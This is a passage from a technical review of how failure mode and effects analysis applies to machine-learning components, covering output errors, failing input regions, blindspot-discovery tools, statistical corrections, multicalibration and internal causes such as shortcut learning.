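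The safety threshold depends on the road. Suppose the lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car 1.9 meters, which leaves 0.80 meters on each side. The team allows 0.40 meters for wind and imprecise steering and wants at least 0.20 meters to spare, so the network may be wrong by up to 0.20 meters. In a lane 3.3 meters wide, the same calculation allows an error of only 0.10 meters, so an error of 0.15 meters is hazardous.

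Smith and colleagues also describe an output that is accurate but hazardous. In their example, a car keeps its lane using a network whose training data did not include removed lane markings. The network detects a removed marking and measures the distance to it correctly. If the valid line is 0.30 meters away and the old line is still faintly visible 0.90 meters beyond it, the network reports 1.20 meters, the exact distance to the old line. The steering may then take the car into the neighboring lane.

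Whether this output is accurate depends on the reference. The error is zero if the network is meant to measure the distance to a marking, but 0.90 meters, a clear failure, if it is meant to measure the distance to the edge of the lane in use. Smith and colleagues take the first view, which is reasonable if the developers labeled every visible line in the same way. Under the second view, the error is an ordinary failure mode, but the team needs test labels that show which lines are valid. Under either view, the team will miss the danger if it tests only how precisely the network measures distances.

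### Expected and unexpected hazards

Smith and colleagues call the ways a component's output can lead to a hazard "hazard contribution modes". These overlap with failure modes, but some failures are harmless and some hazardous outputs are not failures. Smith and colleagues recommend using the two together.

They distinguish four hazard contribution modes, according to whether the output is accurate and whether the developers expected such performance. The removed marking counts as expected and accurate. A network that places a lane line too far away because nobody allowed for sensor errors counts as "expected with error". Missing a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background is "unexpected with error" if the detector did well in testing and such scenes were too rare to appear in the tests.

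The fourth mode is output that is both unexpected and accurate. Smith and colleagues imagine a drone that has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions, and that earns a high reward for banking left in some situations. Another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both to bank right. The other aircraft does, but the drone banks left, so both move toward the same side. The drone has still chosen the best action by the standard of its reward.

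They see little difference in effect between expected and unexpected hazards but suggest different safeguards for each. Developers can largely prevent expected hazards, for example by adding examples of removed markings to the training data. For unexpected hazards, they must rely more on monitors and backup systems that work during operation. The distinction is therefore useful, but an analyst can't make it from the output without knowing what the developers had anticipated, so these four modes are not purely kinds of output error.

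### From a row to a repair

A tester can observe most output errors by comparing the output with a label. These failure modes are also described in the terms in which the next component works. If the sign reader reports 120 where the limit is 60, the cruise control engineer needs no knowledge of neural networks to work out that the car will speed up. In Campean and colleagues' method, a failure mode of the sign reader becomes a possible cause in the worksheet for the whole cruise control. The failure modes also remain valid when developers replace the model. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the same severity ratings for three networks and six ways of combining their votes.

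But the rows don't show when the error is likely. Suppose a network reads 60 as 120 on 6 of 300 test images. The errors may be scattered at random, or all six may come from the only ten images taken in heavy rain. The worksheet shows 2 percent in both cases, although in the second the network misreads 6 of the 10 heavy-rain images this way and none of the others.

The rows are also a poor guide to repairs, because the same wrong output can have different causes. Gao and colleagues say that signs may be misclassified because of a defect in the algorithm, too little training data or ambiguity in the signs themselves. More training images might fix a shortage of data, but they would not make an ambiguous sign clear.

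The same gap affects the choice of safeguards. Gao and colleagues reduce serious errors by having three networks vote, but ECSS recommends against using one learned model to compensate for another, because both may fail for the same reason. Gao and colleagues trained all three networks on the same images, so voting may not catch mistakes that the networks share.

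## Failure modes defined by a region of inputs

A failure mode can be a region of inputs where the model does markedly worse than usual, which machine-learning researchers call a slice, subgroup or blindspot. For example, if a network misreads 6 of 10 speed-limit signs in heavy rain and none in other weather, an analyst can record the failure mode as "misreads speed limits in heavy rain". This entry helps the team decide which images to collect and when the car needs a safeguard. Such entries often include a triggering condition, such as rain.

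### A region with 100 percent error

Every imperfect model has a region where it gets every input wrong. If a network misreads 30 of 1,000 test images, those 30 images are a set with a 100 percent error rate. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same problem in fairness research, where a critic could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, add that developers learn nothing from such a group beyond the list of errors they already have.

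In a worksheet, this row would be circular, because it would describe the failure only as misreading the images that the model misreads. Nobody could apply that description to a new image without already knowing the right answer.

Even a sensible region can have a misleading error rate if someone picks its members by looking at the errors. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of photographs of zebras with people. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a search program may return only the 10 percent that the model gets wrong. A developer who sees only those photographs might conclude that the model is always wrong on zebras with people.

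A team can exclude such regions with three requirements. Let g be a rule that gives 1 for inputs in the region and 0 for all others:

1. g belongs to G, a family of describable regions that the team agreed on before the test.
2. P(g(x) = 1) ≥ a, so the region contains at least a share a of all inputs.
3. P(error | g(x) = 1) ≥ P(error) + t, so the error rate in the region is at least t above the average.

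If G consists of every combination of weather and time of day, "rain at night" can be a failing region. The set of 30 images the network misread can be one only if it contains exactly the images taken in one of those combinations.

The average error rate limits how large a failing region can be. If the average is e, a region that contains a share p of the inputs and has error rate e + t contributes p × (e + t) to the average, which cannot exceed e. With an average of 3 percent and a t of 10 percentage points, a failing region can contain at most 3/13, or 23 percent, of the inputs. A model that is wrong on 40 percent of the inputs in every region has no failing region, so the team still needs a limit on the overall error rate.

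*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a region with the inputs outside it instead of with the average over all inputs. The choice matters more for large regions than for small ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of night images and 2 percent of day images, and there are equally many of each. The average error is then 6 percent, so night is 4 points above the average but 8 points above the rest. If t is 5 points, night is a failing region only when compared with the rest.

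### How the family, a and t change the list

Suppose a team tests a sign reader on 10,000 images and counts the errors:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 45 of 1,500 (3%) |
| Night | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 135 of 500 (27%) |

The average is 3 percent. The error rate is 9 percent for all rain images and 7.8 percent for all night images. The list of failing regions depends on the team's choices:

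| Family G | Minimum share a | Minimum gap t | Failing regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 1% | 5 points | Rain |
| Single conditions | 1% | 4 points | Rain, night |
| Single conditions and pairs | 1% | 5 points | Rain, rain at night |
| Single conditions and pairs | 1% | 10 points | Rain at night |
| Single conditions and pairs | 10% | 5 points | Rain |
| Single conditions and pairs | 10% | 10 points | None |

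The network and its errors are the same in all six rows. A team that lists only "rain" might collect thousands of images of rain in daylight, where the network does no worse than average. A team that sets both limits at 10 would report no failing region, although the network misreads more than a quarter of the signs on rainy nights.

Checking only regions defined by a single condition can miss a problem completely. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it looks fair on each attribute, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man.

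Regions can overlap, unlike the pairs of true and predicted classes. The 135 errors on rainy nights are also errors in rain, so a team that added the two rows would count them twice.

### Collapsed lungs without chest drains

The danger of a family that is too coarse is clearest in medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The paper measures performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

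The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. But a radiologist who looked through its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The researchers then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and measured the two groups separately:

| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
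| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80 percent of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, so they largely determined the average. The network had apparently learned to detect the drain, and it did worst on patients without one. Those patients most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while patients with a drain are usually out of danger.

The same study found a smaller gap in a network that detects hip fractures. The network detected 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so a network that missed all 38 could still have detected 94 percent overall.

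In FMEA terms, "misses a collapsed lung" is one output error, but it calls for different severity ratings in images with and without a chest drain. The team can separate these two regions only if the family of regions it considers distinguishes images by chest drain, and hospital records may not include that information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which covers medical images with incomplete records, also warns that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have.

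Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one. They can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare subgroup. A program can also search for groups, which the experts then interpret. Researchers have since developed many such programs, which differ mainly in where the family of regions comes from.

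### Searching a table of known conditions

When the team already knows which conditions might matter, the search is straightforward:

1. The team lists attributes and their possible values, such as "weather: dry, rain, snow or fog". It can take them from the description of the operating domain.
2. For each test image, a person, a sensor or another model records the value of each attribute.
3. A program calculates the error rate for each value and for each combination of values, up to a chosen number of attributes.
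4. The program drops the regions that are too small or too close to the average and ranks the rest.

Nine yes-or-no attributes, combined at most two at a time, give 9 × 2 = 18 single conditions and 36 × 4 = 144 pairs, or 162 regions. Larger searches can return far too many regions. *CASPER* (2026) describes a tool whose output depends so heavily on the minimum size that its developers added a step to remove redundant regions.

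With images, the second step is usually the hardest, because few collections record whether a pedestrian is half hidden or wears dark clothes. Gannamaneni and colleagues fill in the table with CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image. CLIP's mistakes tend to make a bad region look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 50 percent of people with hats and 2 percent of people without. If only 80 percent of the people CLIP marks as wearing a hat actually have one, the measured miss rate for people with hats is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2 = 40.4 percent. Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how often CLIP is right, then use that estimate to correct the measured rate.

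Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on a classifier that should have recognized a person in each of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. It was right on 94.4 percent. The seven worst regions they found all involved hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and labeled the photograph "artifact". For women in hats, the measured error rate was 38 percent, the corrected estimate was 61 percent, and the true rate, based on human labels, was 69 percent. For people with a hat and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69 percent compared with a true rate of 51 percent. They consider an overestimate the safer mistake.

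They also applied the method to a pedestrian detector trained on street scenes. The detector missed about 6 percent of pedestrians on average but an estimated 22 percent in the worst of its top five regions, which contained 14 percent of all pedestrians. They counted a region as weak if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average. For a model trained on railway scenes, the average error rate was so high that they lowered the threshold to 1.0 times the average, so t was effectively zero.

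The table can only show weaknesses in conditions that someone listed. Gannamaneni and colleagues also left out pedestrians who took up few pixels, because size would have dominated the results and CLIP could not label such small figures well. So "pedestrians far away" could not appear on their list, however often the detector missed them.

### Clustering the errors

A program can also look for regions without a list of conditions. A network turns each image it processes into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and images that the network treats alike tend to have similar numbers. The program groups images with similar numbers and looks for groups with many errors. It shows these groups to a person, who tries to work out what the images in each one have in common.

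In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) were early to call such groups of inputs failure modes. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then flipped a quarter of the pixels in each test image from black to white or the reverse, which lowered the network's accuracy from 99 to 40 percent. They grouped the clean and noisy images using 9,472 numbers from inside the network and the probability it gave to the correct digit. They counted a group as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and the network read less than 99.05 percent of them correctly. About 40 groups met these criteria.

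Three of these groups contained fives that the network tended to classify as eights, often because the noise had closed the loops of the 5. Carlsson and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize each group and replace the network's answer with the group's true digit. On 10,000 newly corrupted images, accuracy rose from 41.1 to 60.5 percent, and the classifiers changed almost no answers on clean images. This is good evidence that the groups captured real patterns. The number of failure modes is less informative because the criteria for counting one were loose. A group of 15 images with a single error would have counted, even though the network was wrong on about 30 percent of all the images, clean and noisy.

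The program in *Domino* uses CLIP's representation instead of the network's own:

1. **Embed.** CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. It can do the same with a phrase, and an image and a phrase that fit together get similar numbers.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model groups images that have similar numbers and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error. A setting controls how much weight it gives to the errors.
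3. **Describe.** The program finds the phrase whose numbers best match what distinguishes the group from the rest of its class.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases, each with one or more known groups on which the classifier did badly. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others, such as collapsed lungs without a drain, broke a pattern the classifier relied on. Domino identified 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the kind of group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

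Plumb and colleagues ran a stricter test. They generated images of colored shapes and trained networks to detect whether each image contained a square. By deliberately mislabeling some training images, such as all those with both a square and a circle, they gave each network one to three known blindspots. A method found a blindspot if the groups it returned covered at least 80 percent of it and at least 80 percent of the images in each of those groups belonged to it. In a second test on photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50 percent.

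| Method | Blindspots found, shapes | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (their own method) | 88% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, despite the easier limits. They also found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had several, often because they merged two into one group. Real networks probably have more than three, so a team that finds no failing region cannot conclude that its network has none.

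Another difficulty is choosing which representation to cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task. If a network has learned to ignore a difference between two scanners, clustering its internal representation may not separate their images. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's representation usually worked better than the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, presumably because the classifier then had to represent that clue. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' chest X-rays, simple clustering produced a high-error group, in which 17 percent of collapsed lungs had drains, and a low-error group, in which 84 percent did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it largely failed to separate the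 known subgroups.

### Descriptions proposed by language models

Newer methods start from a description and then look for matching images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, do this for object detectors:

1. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". It also suggests conditions based on captions of the test images.
2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each description.
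3. A statistical check keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

The third step guards against descriptions that sound plausible but do not predict errors. For example, it rejected "very distant cars", because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 photographs. Three researchers examined the errors of several detectors and defined 21 failing regions. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these regions and to 21 more for a model that outlines objects. A method's score was the share of its ten highest-ranked images for each region that belonged to that region. GH-ESD scored 73 percent, and the best earlier method, HiBug2, scored 63 percent.

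The two methods' lists differed far more in length. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, of which 74 percent were related to one of the researchers' regions, and together they covered 90 percent of those regions. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, too many for any team to work through, of which 36 percent were related, and covered 71 percent. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains that HiBug2 produces so many because it tries every combination of up to three concepts and keeps those on which accuracy is below average. This sets t to zero, so about half of all combinations would qualify by chance.

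Tags also cannot easily express relationships, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not record that a person is in front of the bicycle. That detail helped when Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people. Its mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images.

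The figures of 74 and 90 percent are less certain because Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed GH-ESD's descriptions and also judged whether each description was related to a known region. The benchmark is also cleaner than real test data, since Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with correct ones wherever an error did not fit a known region. They acknowledge that any automatic list of descriptions may be incomplete, and that a test set with too few examples of a condition may not reveal a weakness.

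### False alarms

A search through many regions will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a team records six attributes with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road. To form a region, it either fixes an attribute at one of its four values or leaves it open, which gives five options per attribute:

5⁶ = 15,625 regions

(One of these leaves all six attributes open and is the whole test set.) If the network is equally good everywhere, a test at the 5 percent level still raises a false alarm for about one region in 20:

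15,625 × 0.05 ≈ 780 false alarms

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent with 20 independent tests and more than 99 percent with 100. The regions here overlap, so the tests are not independent. The expected number of false alarms is still about 780, but the actual number can vary widely because a few images may, by chance, set off alarms in many regions at once.

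Setting a minimum size removes most of the regions. With 10,000 images spread evenly, a region that fixes three attributes contains about 156 images, and one that fixes four contains about 39. If the minimum size a is 1 percent, or 100 images, only regions with up to three fixed attributes remain. There are 24 + 240 + 1,280 = 1,544 of these regions, which would produce about 77 false alarms.

The team can also demand stronger evidence. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so the team flags a region only if chance alone would produce a result that bad less than about 3 times in a million (0.05/15,625). This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but it also misses real failures. Suppose the network is wrong on 9 of 100 images in a region, three times the average of 3 percent. Chance alone would produce a result at least this bad about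 3 times in 1,000. That would be strong evidence if the team had tested only one region, but it falls far short of the corrected threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the regions a team reports. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups of people whom a model treats differently:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m regions, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real gap.
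2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × 0.05.
4. Report the first k regions.

With 15,625 regions, a team that reports 20 needs the twentieth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.000064. On average, no more than about one of the 20 would then be a false alarm. Overlapping regions may violate the procedure's assumption that the tests do not depend on each other in certain ways.

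Another remedy is to search on one half of the test data and check the results on the other half. *SubROC* (2025) does this and compares each candidate with 1,000 random sets of images of the same size and class balance. It then applies a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that is valid however the tests depend on each other. If the search half yields 30 candidates, testing only these on the other half at the 5 percent level would produce 1.5 false alarms on average instead of 780, even before any correction. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) also calls for separating the step that proposes a weakness from the step that confirms it. The drawback is that each step has only half as many images of any rare condition.

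A team that wrote "rain at night" in its plan before the test can check that region at the usual 5 percent significance level, since it did not choose the region because the model made errors there. This is a practical reason to agree on a short family of regions in advance. When a failure could be severe, a team may still prefer to follow up on a few false alarms, because checking one takes some extra images, while missing a real failure region could lead to a death.

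### Multicalibration

Developers can train a model to meet a standard in every region of the family, instead of looking for failing regions one by one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how to do this for models that output probabilities. Such a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, as Burton's guarantees can require. It is multicalibrated if this holds, within a margin α, in every region of a chosen family, provided each region contains at least a share γ of the population.

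Suppose a sign reader is 90 percent confident about each of 1,000 signs and gets 900 right, so it is calibrated overall. But it gets only 50 of the 100 signs from rainy nights right, compared with 850 of the other 900. If the family of regions includes "rain at night", the model is not multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly looks for a region and a confidence level where the predictions are off by more than α, and corrects them. Here it would lower the confidence to about 50 percent on rainy nights and raise it to about 94 percent elsewhere.

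They prove that the corrections stop after a limited number of steps and cost almost nothing in accuracy. The number of examples they need grows with

log(number of regions) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Doubling the family from 15,625 to 31,250 regions adds only about 7 percent to this number. Halving the minimum size γ multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the margin α multiplies it by 45. Computing time is a bigger obstacle to a large family, because the general algorithm has to check every region. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that avoiding this check is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

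The guarantee covers only the chosen family of groups. If none of those groups is defined by chest drains, a multicalibrated model can still be badly overconfident about patients without one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that no guarantee could cover every possible group. In their example, a forecaster predicts an 80 percent chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast looks poor on the two sunny days, but those days, like the set of misclassified images, can be identified only afterwards.

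Multicalibration also doesn't prevent errors. The sign reader still misreads half of those signs on rainy nights, but it now reports a confidence of 50 percent, so the car can respond as it would to an unknown sign. The failure "misreads signs on rainy nights" stays in the worksheet, but the failure "misreads signs on rainy nights with high confidence" should become much rarer.

### A region that nobody can describe

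Clustering sometimes produces a group of images with a high error rate and no obvious common feature. Gannamaneni and colleagues doubt that such groups are much use, because developers would not know which new images to collect. When they ran Domino on the celebrity photographs, its top group contained 64 percent of the people the classifier had missed, and Domino's description of the group was too generic to help. A group that contains most of the errors is close to the trivial region. Another method, Spotlight, gave no descriptions, and people who inspected its top group found it hard to say what set those images apart.

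Descriptions written by people are also unreliable. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports that different users formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on other images that fitted it. A team that writes "misreads signs under bridges" after looking at such a group therefore has to test the network on new images of signs under bridges.

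A region can be useful even if no one has described it in words. Carlsson and colleagues' classifiers recognized noisy digits from each group and corrected many of the network's answers without such a description. A failing region, unlike the set of all misclassified images, must have a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to it without knowing the right answer. A program that measures how close an image is to the center of a cluster is such a rule, as long as the team finalizes it before testing it on new images.

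An unnamed region therefore seems to belong in the worksheet provisionally, if it has passed a test on new data. The team can enter it as "misreads signs in cluster 17" and store the program that recognizes the cluster with some typical images. Running the program on recordings from the road gives an estimate of occurrence. Severity is harder to estimate because the cluster may contain both stop signs and parking signs, so the team should rate the worst plausible error in the cluster. The first action for the row is to find out what the images have in common.

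Retraining the network may also make the row unusable. If the cluster comes from the network's own internal representation, the numbers that define it change, and the team can no longer tell which images belong to cluster 17. A cluster in CLIP's representation stays the same after retraining, as does "rain at night", so the team can check whether the new network still fails on those images.

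## Failure modes defined by an internal cause

Suppose a network misreads speed-limit signs on rainy nights, and its developers find that its training data had almost no images of rain at night. They could name the failure mode after this gap in the data. Many lists of machine-learning failures include names for causes, such as "relies on the background", "class missing from the training data" or "badly chosen objective". Naming the cause points to a repair, which naming the output error or the input region often doesn't.

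But FMEA already has a column for causes. If the team enters "too few images of rainy nights" as the failure mode, it can't rate severity, because the row doesn't specify what the car will do wrong. The shortage may make the network miss signs, misread them or report the wrong distance. It may also do no harm, if the network still reads signs well on rainy nights.

### When a cause can be a failure mode

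The cause of a failure at one level can be a failure mode at the level below, as with the valve that cannot open. A lack of rainy-night images is a cause for the engineer who analyzes the sign reader, but a failure mode for the person who collects the images. The collector's task has its own requirement, such as "supply at least 500 images for each combination of weather and time of day", which anyone can check by counting.

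Treating a cause as a failure mode works less well inside the network. "Relies on the background" would be a failure mode of a part whose function was to ignore the background, but training, rather than the developers, determines what each part does. A cause can therefore serve as a failure mode if it belongs to something with its own function, and if people can tell whether it performs that function before the network makes a mistake.

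### From training data to unsafe action

Burton adapts the chain from fault to error to failure to trained models. Applied to a pedestrian detector, it has four steps:

1. The training data or the network's architecture has a limitation. For example, few of the images show wheelchair users.
2. The limitation leaves the model with an insufficiency. Here, it generalizes poorly to wheelchair users.
3. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency. A wheelchair user crosses the road, and the detector reports nothing.
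4. Later processing doesn't compensate for the error, and the car fails to brake.

Burton treats the insufficiencies in the second step as the failure modes. Engineers can then look in both directions, for design measures that prevent the insufficiency and for measures in operation that stop an error from becoming an unsafe action. His example analysis of a pedestrian detector nevertheless keeps the output error, the insufficiency and the cause in separate columns. These are four of its rows, in simplified wording:

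| Output error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design measure | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalization | Incomplete specification and oversight | Balanced training set | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalization | Incomplete specification and oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False pedestrian | Lack of generalization | Conditions differ from training | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
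| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Robustness certificates |

"Lack of generalization" appears with three different output errors. A team that named the failure mode only by this phrase would have to give a missed pedestrian and a falsely detected one the same severity. The phrase is also a weak explanation, since a model that makes many errors on new images generalizes poorly by definition.

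How well a safeguard works also depends on the kind of error. Burton notes that later processing may have more trouble detecting missed objects than false ones. He measures a safeguard by its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors in a given class that it detects. If a detector misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians and a radar check catches 90 percent of the misses, two remain. The same check might catch a different share of false pedestrians, so the team needs the output error in the row to calculate how many errors remain.

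### Looking for deviations at three levels

Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to find out how a plant could depart from its design. They combine guide words such as "no" and "more" with properties of the process to get deviations such as "no flow". Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the method to systems with trained models. They apply it to an underwater robot that uses a neural network to find its dock, and look for deviations at three levels:

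| Level | Part | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | No data from the sensor |
| Development lifecycle | Labeling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong training settings |

At the system level, misclassification is one cause of a crash. Analysts then look for the causes of misclassification at a lower level. Qi and colleagues call the dangers there "latent hazards" because a wrong label cannot damage the robot until it affects something the robot does. They treat each layer as a separate part in networks of up to five layers, and group the layers of larger networks into blocks. Analysts can stop before this level if they have already dealt with every hazard higher up.

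The lifecycle level is the more convincing of the two additions. A team can observe a "wrong label" by having a second group of people check the labels. "Wrong extraction" is much harder to observe, because nobody has written down what the layers should extract. Without another test, the team will notice wrong extraction only when the output is wrong, so the row will add little to "misclassification".

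Connecting the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words, so that "no localization" in the development lifecycle might be related to "no action" in the system. They acknowledge that this works only in the ideal case where the experts have chosen identical words. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes to threats, but its numbers are only illustrative.

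### Lists that mix levels

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 failures that attackers cause and six that happen unintentionally. One of the six, incomplete testing, is something developers do rather than something the model does. For example, a network that nobody has tested in fog might still work perfectly there.

A newer example is the table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI and has 12 rows. It gives typical causes, warning signs and safeguards for each failure mode, but the failure modes themselves are of different kinds. Six entries from the two lists show the mixture:

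| Entry | List | What it describes | What a worksheet row still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete testing | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Cause, in the development process | The errors that better tests would have revealed |
| Memory poisoning | Pan and colleagues | Cause, such as a false entry in an agent's memory | What the agent then does wrong |
| Common corruption | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Condition, such as fog or a tilted image | What the model outputs for such an image |
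| Distribution or concept drift | Pan and colleagues | Condition, such as new users or sensors | Which outputs become wrong |
| Hallucination | Pan and colleagues | Output error, such as an invented source | Nothing essential |
| Side effects | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Harm, such as a vase that a robot knocks over | The action that caused the harm |

Pan and colleagues also classify one cause inconsistently. Their text lists "shortcut learning" as a model failure, but their table lists reliance on surface cues, which is much the same thing, as a cause of brittleness. Burton counts distributional shift as a cause, although both lists classify it as a failure mode.

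A mixed list can distort the occurrence ratings. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in fog, and its developers never trained or tested it in fog. The miss fits "common corruption", "distributional shift" and "incomplete testing", so a team that kept a row for each could count one event three times.

This matters less for Siva Kumar and colleagues' purpose, which was to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They report that Microsoft used the list to help change its software development process. A checklist that mixes causes and harms can still remind people of things they would have forgotten.

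### Shortcuts

Even a cause in the right column is of little use if nobody can confirm that it is the real one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes one kind of cause that testers can often identify, the shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position instead of appearance.

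At least three rules would have passed the first test. The network could have used shape, location or, since the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. Testers could not have distinguished these rules by adding more images with the same arrangement. Moving the shapes rules out location, and varying their size rules out counting pixels. Testers can therefore find out which cue a network uses without looking inside it, provided they think of the cue and can change it separately from the others.

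Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Identifying the cue does not fully explain why the network relies on it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, training data, objective and training procedure all influence which rule a network learns. In the stars and moons example, the data made location a useful cue, but a convolutional network could not have used it because it applies the same filters across the whole image. The reliance on location therefore has its own causes in the images and the architecture, and developers could change either.

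Removing the cue may not be enough either. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past hiring decisions to favor men. Leaving out applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

A team can restate a suspected shortcut as a failure mode that testers can observe. For example, "relies on the background" becomes "changes its answer when only the background changes", and the team records the reliance in the cause column. The team still has to decide that the answer should not depend on the background. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations.

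### Equal test scores, different behavior

Sometimes the training data do not determine which weaknesses a network will have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 in exactly the same way, except for the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and under more difficult conditions:

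| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on pixelated images varied over 20 times as much. A copy one standard deviation above the average would get 22.1 percent of the pixelated images right, and one standard deviation below it, 17.3 percent. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, but on about 51 percent of the photographs of objects in unusual settings.

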